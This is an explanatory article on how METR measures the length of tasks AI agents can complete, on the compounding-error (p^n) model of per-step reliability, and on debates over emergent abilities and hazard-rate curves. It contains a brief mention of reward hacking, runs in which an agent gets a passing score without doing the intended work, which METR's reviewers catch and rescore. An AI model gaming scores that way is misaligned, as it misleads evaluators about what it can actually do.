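# Per-Step Reliability and the Length of Tasks AI Agents Can Complete

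## How is the length of a task an AI agent can complete measured?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Many of the tasks people would like to give agents are long, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If every step has to be right, the chance of finishing depends very steeply on per-step reliability, the probability that the agent gets a single step right. A modest gain in per-step reliability could then turn an agent that almost never finishes a week's work into one that usually does, so agents might quickly go from useless to capable at long tasks, including dangerous ones. Testing this idea first requires a way to measure the length of a task.

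### Steps and human time

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a surrounding program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. On each turn of the loop, the model receives a record of the work so far and outputs an action, such as a command to run or a change to a file. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Literally, a step is one turn of this loop. For the argument about reliability, though, a step is a piece of work that can go right or wrong and on which later work depends. One turn may not match one step in this second sense, since opening a file takes a turn and hardly ever goes wrong, and a single turn can also produce a two-hundred-line program that involves a dozen decisions.

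Neither sense gives a task a fixed length. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents tend to take fewer actions than people on the same task, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. The step count therefore depends on who does the task. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the number of actions was one intuition for what his team wanted to capture, but he called it "problematic and mushy" as something to measure. The team chose human task time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

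Human task time puts a three-second question and a day of programming on one scale. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), describes it as a common currency for very different kinds of task. But it is an imperfect stand-in for steps, and Daniel Filan raised one reason when he interviewed Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, about as long as an easy differential equation takes someone who knows how to solve it, yet the equation is in an obvious sense harder. Rein answered that the measure leaves out expertise on purpose. Models could already solve olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone, but they still failed at errands a little harder than booking a flight. He thought that what remains after factoring out expertise may be closer to agency, though he did not want to claim too much.

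The tasks do not cleanly separate expertise from serial action either. One of the long tasks is to find a collision (two inputs that give the same output) in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein described it as requiring more expertise than serial action. An agent that starts to succeed at longer tasks may therefore be making fewer mistakes per step, or it may know more.

### METR's procedure

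The procedure comes from a METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and begins with the choice of tasks. The paper's 170 tasks include 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, and 66 "software atomic actions" of 1 to 30 seconds. The last group is the closest the method comes to testing single steps. According to the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the researchers wrote these items to represent small actions that the longer tasks also require. Five examples from the paper show the range.

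| Human task time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on graphics processors, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

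Every task must be self-contained, so that a competent outsider can do it from the instructions and files supplied, and a program must be able to score the result. Many tasks are scored pass or fail. For continuous scores, the researchers set a passing threshold that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, they used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

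METR then times skilled professionals doing the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. METR gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work fast. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein says METR uses the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and a few slow attempts should not dominate the figure. The researchers estimated the length of 21 of the original tasks because they had no human times for them.

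These human times are probably the least certain numbers in the procedure. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the calculation, although only 286 of the 558 human attempts it collected on tasks of a minute or more succeeded. One of the paper's main authors, in a January 2026 note for METR (2026), defends the omission by arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But when a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to count failures as evidence of a longer task, every horizon grew by 28 to 47%. Such an error shifts all models' figures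 in the same direction, so it affects comparisons between models less than it affects any single figure.

Each agent then attempts each task several times (eight in the paper, six in METR's later practice), within limits on time and on the amount of text it may produce. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold beforehand, using a separate set of practice tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which an agent got a passing score without doing the intended work (reward hacking) and rescore them where necessary.

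METR now has, for every task, a human time and the agent's success rate. Through these points it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted end-to-end success, the probability that the agent completes the whole task correctly in one attempt, and t is the human task time. The other two quantities, β and h, describe the agent. Their fitted values are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. The slope, β, determines how fast predicted success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the human task time at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success, because the exponent is zero and P is one half when t equals h. Because the formula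 uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from one hour to two.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and P = 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, and P drops to about 23%. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55.

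The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. To reach those odds, the two-hour task length must be halved ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 times, which gives about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a few failures on very easy tasks flatten all of it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To test this effect, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

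Multiplying a task's human time by the same factor does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

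METR's suite has few very long tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the version it was using in May 2026. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), responds to this shortage. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

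### What a time horizon does not mean

In a two-hour horizon, the two hours are the time a person would need for the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. People often misread the figure as how long the agent can work unattended. An agent that succeeds at such a task is typically several times faster than a person, and an agent that runs for a long time may still fail.

The figure also depends on the kind of work tested, so it doesn't describe jobs in general. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the same method to tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Even within software, the human times are those of a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knows the project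 would often need less time. The tests are also less messy than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score.

METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. This restriction suits the argument about per-step reliability, because an early mistake in debugging can undo everything after it, whereas a mistake in one of the thousand problems doesn't affect the other 999 answers.

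A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the agent has an even chance on each task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. The results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, were between these two extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes it harder to infer a per-step error rate from a time horizon. If failures came only from random slips, spread evenly over tasks of similar length, most of those tasks should have shown mixed results. A task that an agent fails on every attempt more likely contains something it cannot do.

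An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail a good share of tasks shorter than two hours, so one cannot safely hand over all of them. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a 99% horizon would be useful, but METR does not report one. On the curve from the worked example, 99% success corresponds to a human task time of about 36 seconds, but that figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, in the region where a few stray failures distort it most. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, because a narrow set could easily miss the kind of task the agent fails in actual use. Many of those tasks would have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time. The scoring would also have to be nearly flawless, because if 2% of the tasks were broken,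 no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% ones, but it infers this from the lower success rates.

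## Why would a small gain in per-step reliability make long tasks feasible?

The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a task consists of n steps and the agent has the same probability p of getting each one right. Suppose also that a mistake on one step has no bearing on the chance of a mistake on another, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single one spoils the task. The agent then succeeds only if it gets every step right. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so end-to-end success is

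P = pⁿ

To find the longest task the agent can do at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms, which gives n ln(p) = ln(s). Writing H for this length,

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), and the formula becomes

H ≈ −ln(s) / (1 − p)

For a 50% success rate, −ln(s) is 0.693, so the horizon in steps is about 0.7 divided by the per-step error rate.

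| Per-step reliability (p) | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | practically zero | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Increasing an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing a 1,000-step task from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3.

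The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, while raising it from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by a fixed proportion, whatever the per-step accuracy. The 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes 693-step tasks half the time can reach 99% success only on tasks of up to ten steps.

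### Parts in series

Engineers used this formula long before anyone applied it to language models. According to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the team behind the V-1, a German missile of the Second World War, developed what was probably the first reliability model. Eric Pieruschka reasoned that if one part survives with probability 1/x, then n identical parts all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. The general version, sometimes called Lusser's law after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser, multiplies the reliabilities of parts that may differ. It applies to any series system, which fails as soon as any part fails. Such a system is less reliable than its worst part. For example, two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76.

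When steps differ in reliability, raising the average can help little if the worst step doesn't improve. Suppose a task has 99 steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. The whole task succeeds 45% of the time, and making the other 99 steps perfect raises that only to 50%.

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) applies the product rule to economics. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. Kremer models a firm whose product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's task, and expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. Halving q in two tasks cuts expected output by 75%. Firms in the model cannot make up for low skill by hiring more workers,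 just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Small differences in skill therefore produce large differences in output, which Kremer offers as one reason why incomes differ so much between countries.

Kremer then lets firms choose how complex a product to make, and here his theory comes closest to the argument about agents. An extra task makes the product more valuable but adds another opportunity to ruin it. If B(n) is the value of output per task when everything goes right, the best n satisfies

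−ln(q) = B′(n) / B(n)

The left side is the proportional loss from one more chance of a mistake, and the right side is the proportional gain from more complexity. If B grows with the square root of n, for example, the best number of tasks is about 50 when q is 0.99 and about 100 when q is 0.995. As before, halving the error rate doubles the length, but here it is the length of the work worth attempting. Kremer uses the result to explain why rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft and poor countries in simpler ones such as textiles.

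He also noticed that the number of tasks depends partly on how the work is described. In his example, a waiter's work could count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking orders, bringing food and handling payment) with a q of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give the same chance of a successful meal, but the 50% horizon is 23 tasks in the first and 69 in the second. A figure such as "99% per step" therefore means little until someone specifies how big a step is. Measuring tasks by how long they take a human avoids this problem, because dividing an hour's work into more steps does not make it longer.

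### Diminishing returns on one step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, stated the horizon formula as a proposition about language models. They assumed constant step accuracy and no self-correction, and noted that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Under these assumptions, success shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer if step accuracy p is fixed, but the feasible length grows without limit as p approaches 1. Sinha and colleagues found that the number of steps gained per unit of accuracy is about 0.693 / (1 − p)², which is a hundred times larger at 99% accuracy than at 90%.

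For the 50% horizon to double repeatedly from 1 step to 128, step accuracy must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 97.9%, 98.9% and then 99.5%. The accuracy gains soon shrink by about half with each doubling, so progress on a short-task benchmark would appear to be running out even as the horizon kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short-task benchmarks understate the value of further investment in computing power.

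The formula alone isn't enough to establish that conclusion. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete, but the formula doesn't show how hard it will be to halve the rate again. If the remaining errors are harder to fix, each halving could take far more effort than the one before, and the diminishing returns would be real.

The formula is also easy to fit after the fact. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using language models to answer questions in static analysis, which means inspecting a program's code without running it. With Qwen 72B, an agent that called tools over several steps got 25% of results right, while another method got 58%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and the researchers noted that even 90% accuracy per step would reduce end-to-end success to roughly 59%, though they acknowledged that they had not isolated this effect experimentally.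 Compounding alone would need a per-step accuracy of about 75% to produce the agent's score, but nobody measured per-step accuracy, and some value of it would have fitted almost any shortfall. The researchers also saw agents go round in exploratory loops, which doesn't fit the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

### Two senses of "threshold"

The formula has no threshold of reliability beyond which long tasks suddenly become possible. The horizon is three steps at 80% step accuracy and between six and seven at 90%. Sinha and colleagues point to sharp growth in the horizon beyond 80%, but the curve seems to take off wherever it first rises visibly above the bottom of the chart, and a different vertical scale would move that point.

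Something like a threshold appears only on a chart of success against per-step reliability, p, for a task of fixed length. For a 1,000-step task, the success rate stays near zero until p passes 99%, then climbs from 10% to 90% while p rises by 0.22 percentage points. The same climb takes 2.2 points for a 100-step task, so the threshold gets steeper as tasks get longer.

On a chart of the same success rates against the logarithm of the error rate, every halving of the error rate takes up the same width. Success on the 1,000-step task is 0.03% at an error rate of 0.8%, and six successive halvings, down to 0.0125%, raise it to 2%, 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. Each halving replaces the success rate with roughly its square root. Raising success from 10% to 90% takes about a 22-fold drop in the error rate, or four and a half halvings, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. The curve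 for a longer task is therefore just as steep on this chart, but it sits at lower error rates.

Claims that agents will suddenly become able to do long tasks often rely on the first chart, but the second may describe the situation better. If developers reduce the error rate by the same proportion each year, a long task becomes feasible gradually, at a pace that depends on how long it takes to halve the error rate. If one new training method removes most errors at once, the success rate will jump because of the method, not because of the task's length. The pⁿ model is compatible with both gradual and sudden improvement.

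A steady fall in the error rate can look like a sudden gain in ability to someone who sees only finished tasks. If an agent has a 2% chance of completing the 1,000-step task, an evaluator who gives it 20 attempts will probably see no successes. After the error rate halves once more, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 94%.

There could also be a threshold at which the steps themselves abruptly become unreliable. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) tested for one in three controlled environments by increasing how much an agent had to keep track of and how far the pieces depended on one another. Success dropped sharply from high to very low, and near the boundary the agent's picture of its surroundings generally went wrong before it took its first invalid action. If per-step reliability p stayed constant, the number of steps would have to grow about 22-fold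 for success to fall from 90% to 10%. A much narrower transition suggests that the heavier load also made each step harder. The study sampled a finite grid of difficulty levels, so the curve could still be steep but smooth. Changing the model moved the boundary, so a modest improvement in a model could produce an abrupt gain on a task just beyond the old boundary.

### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

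An earlier dispute about language models involved the same arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, which larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They warned that strict scoring of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and that scoring only the final answer to a multi-step problem might do the same.

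Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a mathematical model and tested it. Language models write in tokens, which are short chunks of text. Suppose the chance p of getting one token right improves smoothly as models get bigger, and an answer of L tokens earns credit only if all of them are right. Accuracy is then about pᴸ. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 80% to 95% raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs gives an average of 2.5, then 1, then 0.25, in direct proportion to the error rate.

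Schaeffer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On the longer answers, all-or-nothing accuracy rose sharply with model size, whereas a score based on the number of wrong tokens improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gave credit only when the model put the most probability on the correct option. They produced a similar jump in an image classifier's score by giving credit only when it labelled every image in a set correctly.

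"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some published jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the models. It acknowledges that tokens are not really independent and does not deny that genuine emergence could occur.

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same effect in chains of reasoning. Their questions took five to seven steps. One asks for the lunar date three days after the birthday of someone who said, on Korea's Foundation Day in 1993, that their birthday had been two days earlier. Scores stayed near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose sharply. Yet a straight line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which was a simple division in half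 of the questions. Son and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated. That is plausible, but accumulated errors should bend the curve a little at each step, not only at the end. Each of the two question sets also had only 50 items.

The same reasoning applies to missing skills as well as slips. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports that image-generating models rapidly learned to combine concepts, and explains this with a toy model in which a combination requires all of its component abilities at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) contains a result very close to the horizon formula. If a model's loss (its prediction error) falls by a factor of k, the theory predicts that the model will perform as well on combinations of k skills as it previously did on single skills. Under the theory's assumed scaling law, each tenfold increase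 in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine at the same level of performance, from one to two to four.

Scoring rules do not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests by the probability that models gave to the correct answer and by the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far those probabilities were off. Performance still rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level. Each question required a single choice rather than a long string of tokens, so the pⁿ argument explains little of this result. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci surveyed the debate in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and concluded that continuous scores smooth out some discontinuities but not others.

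Calling a sudden jump in performance a "mirage" can also mislead when tasks are long. Exact match may be the right measure of consequences, even though it is a poor way to forecast progress. If one wrong line stops a 1,000-line program from running, its user gains nothing from the 999 correct lines. The jump in usefulness is then real, even though someone who had measured per-step error could have predicted it.

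### Assumptions that can fail

The pⁿ model depends on several assumptions, and their failures do not all push in the same direction.

- The steps are equally reliable, or at least none is far worse than the rest. If a task includes one step that the agent cannot do at all, greater care on the other steps is worthless.
- Reliability stays constant during a run. It may fall as the record of the work gets longer, or as the agent's own mistakes build up in it, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments.
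- Errors are independent. Suppose half of all runs go perfectly and the other half have a p of 0.98, for an average of 0.99. Success on 100 steps is then 57%, not 37%, because the mistakes cluster in runs that would have failed anyway.
- The agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that tests its work can recover from many errors, and what counts is then the rate of errors that it fails to correct.
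- Every step matters. Real work contains plenty of harmless mistakes, so counting all of them makes long tasks look harder than they are.
- The number of steps is fixed. Sinha and colleagues note that in real agentic tasks both the number of actions and the accuracy of each can depend on the plan, so a better agent may get further by finding a shorter route, with no improvement in p.

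## Do success rates fall with task length as the simple model predicts?

The pⁿ formula needs a count of steps, which METR's tasks don't have, so in 2025 Toby Ord used minutes instead. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, however far into the task it is. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, so Ord's proposal is a constant-hazard model.

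Success then decays as a radioactive isotope does. If H is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Ord calls H the agent's half-life. The formula is still pⁿ, but n now counts minutes instead of steps. Under this formula, GPT-5, with a published horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would have about a 0.5% chance of failing in each minute.

In the simple model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. The model also implies that an agent seven hours into an eight-hour task has the same chance of finishing as one starting a one-hour task. Ord thought this would be surprising in something that reasons. He took the model's apparent fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents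 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* concludes from this that newer models were cutting the hazard by about the same proportion at every length. The inference holds whether or not the hazard is constant, because dividing the hazard by some factor at every point stretches the whole success curve sideways. The horizons at all success rates then grow by that factor, and nothing else makes them all grow equally.

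### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 1/69 of it. Without measured 99% horizons, we can test only the 80% prediction.

Ord laid exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 50% horizon was 3.9 times the 80% horizon, while the constant-hazard model predicts a ratio of 3.1. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but most of the pairs of 50% and 80% horizons that METR has published since then have ratios even further from 3.1.

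| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (predicted: 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 10.3 |

All five miss in the same direction, but the individual figures are uncertain. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes around the 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a range from under two hours to over twenty for Claude Opus 4.5. METR also calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so their ratio depends only on the curve's slope, which a handful of tasks can change. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. Under the squaring rule, it should have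 solved roughly 36% of the longer tasks, so success fell faster over that range than a constant hazard predicts.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Only the Opus 4.6 row uses the corrected method. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's data, and its slope for GPT-5 on the original tasks implies a ratio of 3.5, close to Ord's prediction of 3.1. On the enlarged suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, the same model's ratio was 5.7. GPT-5 alone is therefore weak evidence, but Zhao's slopes for all ten leading models on the enlarged suite imply ratios between 4.0 and 9.8, all above Ord's prediction.

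Errors in the human times could explain some of this. If METR lists a four-hour task as a one-hour task, agents will seem to fail too often at one hour, and enough errors of that kind flatten the curve. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With this correction, four curves gave Opus 4.6 ratios between 5.0 and 6.0. These are still well above 3.1, though METR warned that the method is very uncertain.

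Much of the remaining mismatch comes from the easiest tasks. An agent with a constant hazard and a 12-hour half-life should fail a 15-minute task about 1.4% of the time and a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and each failure counts heavily against a curve that makes it so unlikely. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success, the ratio dropped from about 10 to about 4. Some of those failures may be lapses by the model and some may be faults in the tasks, but a single half-life can't account for either kind.

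### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the next-simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ is the task length at which the success rate has dropped to 37%, and κ determines how the hazard changes with length. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rises with length if κ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

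Every model Hamilton tested had a κ below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people who attempted the same tasks had a value of about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published less than two weeks later, Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number can always fit at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. Ord put the typical κ at about 0.6 and noticed that it had hardly changed as models improved. The gains had come through λ, which is consistent with his earlier inference that newer models reduce the hazard by the same proportion everywhere.

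The next table shows what κ does to an agent's results when its 50% horizon stays the same.

| κ | Success at ⅛ of the 50% horizon | Success at 8 times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 0.4% | 1/3.1 | 1/69 |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 82% | 9% | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 |
| 0.37 (people) | 73% | 22% | 1/21 | 1/93,000 |

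A low κ raises success rates on long tasks and lowers them on short ones. Ord's 2025 essay had already noted the first effect in METR's human data, where people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but this comes from halving the success rate each time task length doubles, when the model squares it. The correct prediction is 0.4%, which makes the human result more striking. With a κ of 0.37, the predicted success rate at 12 hours is 22%.

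High reliability is where the choice of curve matters most. The 99% horizon follows from setting S(t) to 0.99 and to 0.5 and dividing:

(ln 0.5 / ln 0.99)^(1/κ) = 69^(1/0.6) ≈ 1,160

GPT-5's estimated 99% horizon depends on the curve used. A constant hazard gives two minutes. A Weibull curve gives 75 seconds with a κ of 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, and seven seconds with a κ of 0.6. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the model's published 50% and 80% horizons, gives 29 seconds. Ord cites a wider gap, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

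The logistic and Weibull curves perform about equally well. Hamilton found that the logistic fit slightly better. When METR tested predictions on families of tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull did about as well as most versions of the logistic. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he considers it more plausible a priori. The human row of the table is a reason for caution, because it implies that people with a 90-minute horizon can be 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. That is absurd, so the pattern behind the low κ in the human data can't extend to very short tasks.

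### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A hazard that falls as tasks get longer does not necessarily mean that an agent's hazard falls as it works on a task. METR's four-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour tasks, so the curve compares separate sets of tasks and doesn't measure how an agent's hazard changes partway through one. The curve therefore doesn't support the phrase "as a Task Goes On" in the title of Ord's second essay. His first essay had already noted in a footnote that if some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time, averaging them makes the hazard seem to fall even when it is constant within each task.

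Two groups of tasks are enough to show the effect. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each group.

| Human task time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | A single half-life of 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 96% | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| 1.5 h | 88% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
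| 4 h | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 h | 50% | practically zero | 25% | 2.5% |

Lengthening the tasks from zero to half an hour reduces the number of successes by 27%. Lengthening them from four hours to four and a half reduces the remaining successes by only 4.5%, because by then almost all of them are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the column for all tasks would conclude that the hazard had fallen sixfold. The 80% horizon in this example is 20 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4.5 times as long, a ratio within the range that Zhao's slopes imply for real agents. Zhao made the same point with simulated data in which every task had a constant hazard and difficulty varied widely. A Weibull curve fitted to those data had a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the leading models.

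In the two-group example, the 99% horizon is about 49 seconds over all tasks but seven minutes for the easy ones. Someone who could identify the easy tasks in advance could delegate those of up to seven minutes to the same agent and still expect a success rate of at least 99%.

Repeated attempts show that METR's tasks differ this much. For about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR got the same result on every attempt, with successes and failures about equally common. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and failures were independent, six attempts at a task in that range would all have the same result no more than about 7% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole enlarged suite. When they grouped the runs by model and task, 83% of the groups had the same result on every run. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates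 on the fitted curves, about 60% of the groups would have.

So a constant-hazard model with one half-life per agent does not describe the whole suite. The model could still hold for each task separately, with a different half-life for each.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Zhao proved that different hazards within tasks can produce the same curve across tasks. If each task follows a Weibull curve with some shape k, and tasks also vary in difficulty, a fitted κ of 0.6 could come from any k of 0.6 or more. The hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. The same is true for METR's logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most of the leading models. Adding more tasks would make the estimate of the curve more precise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

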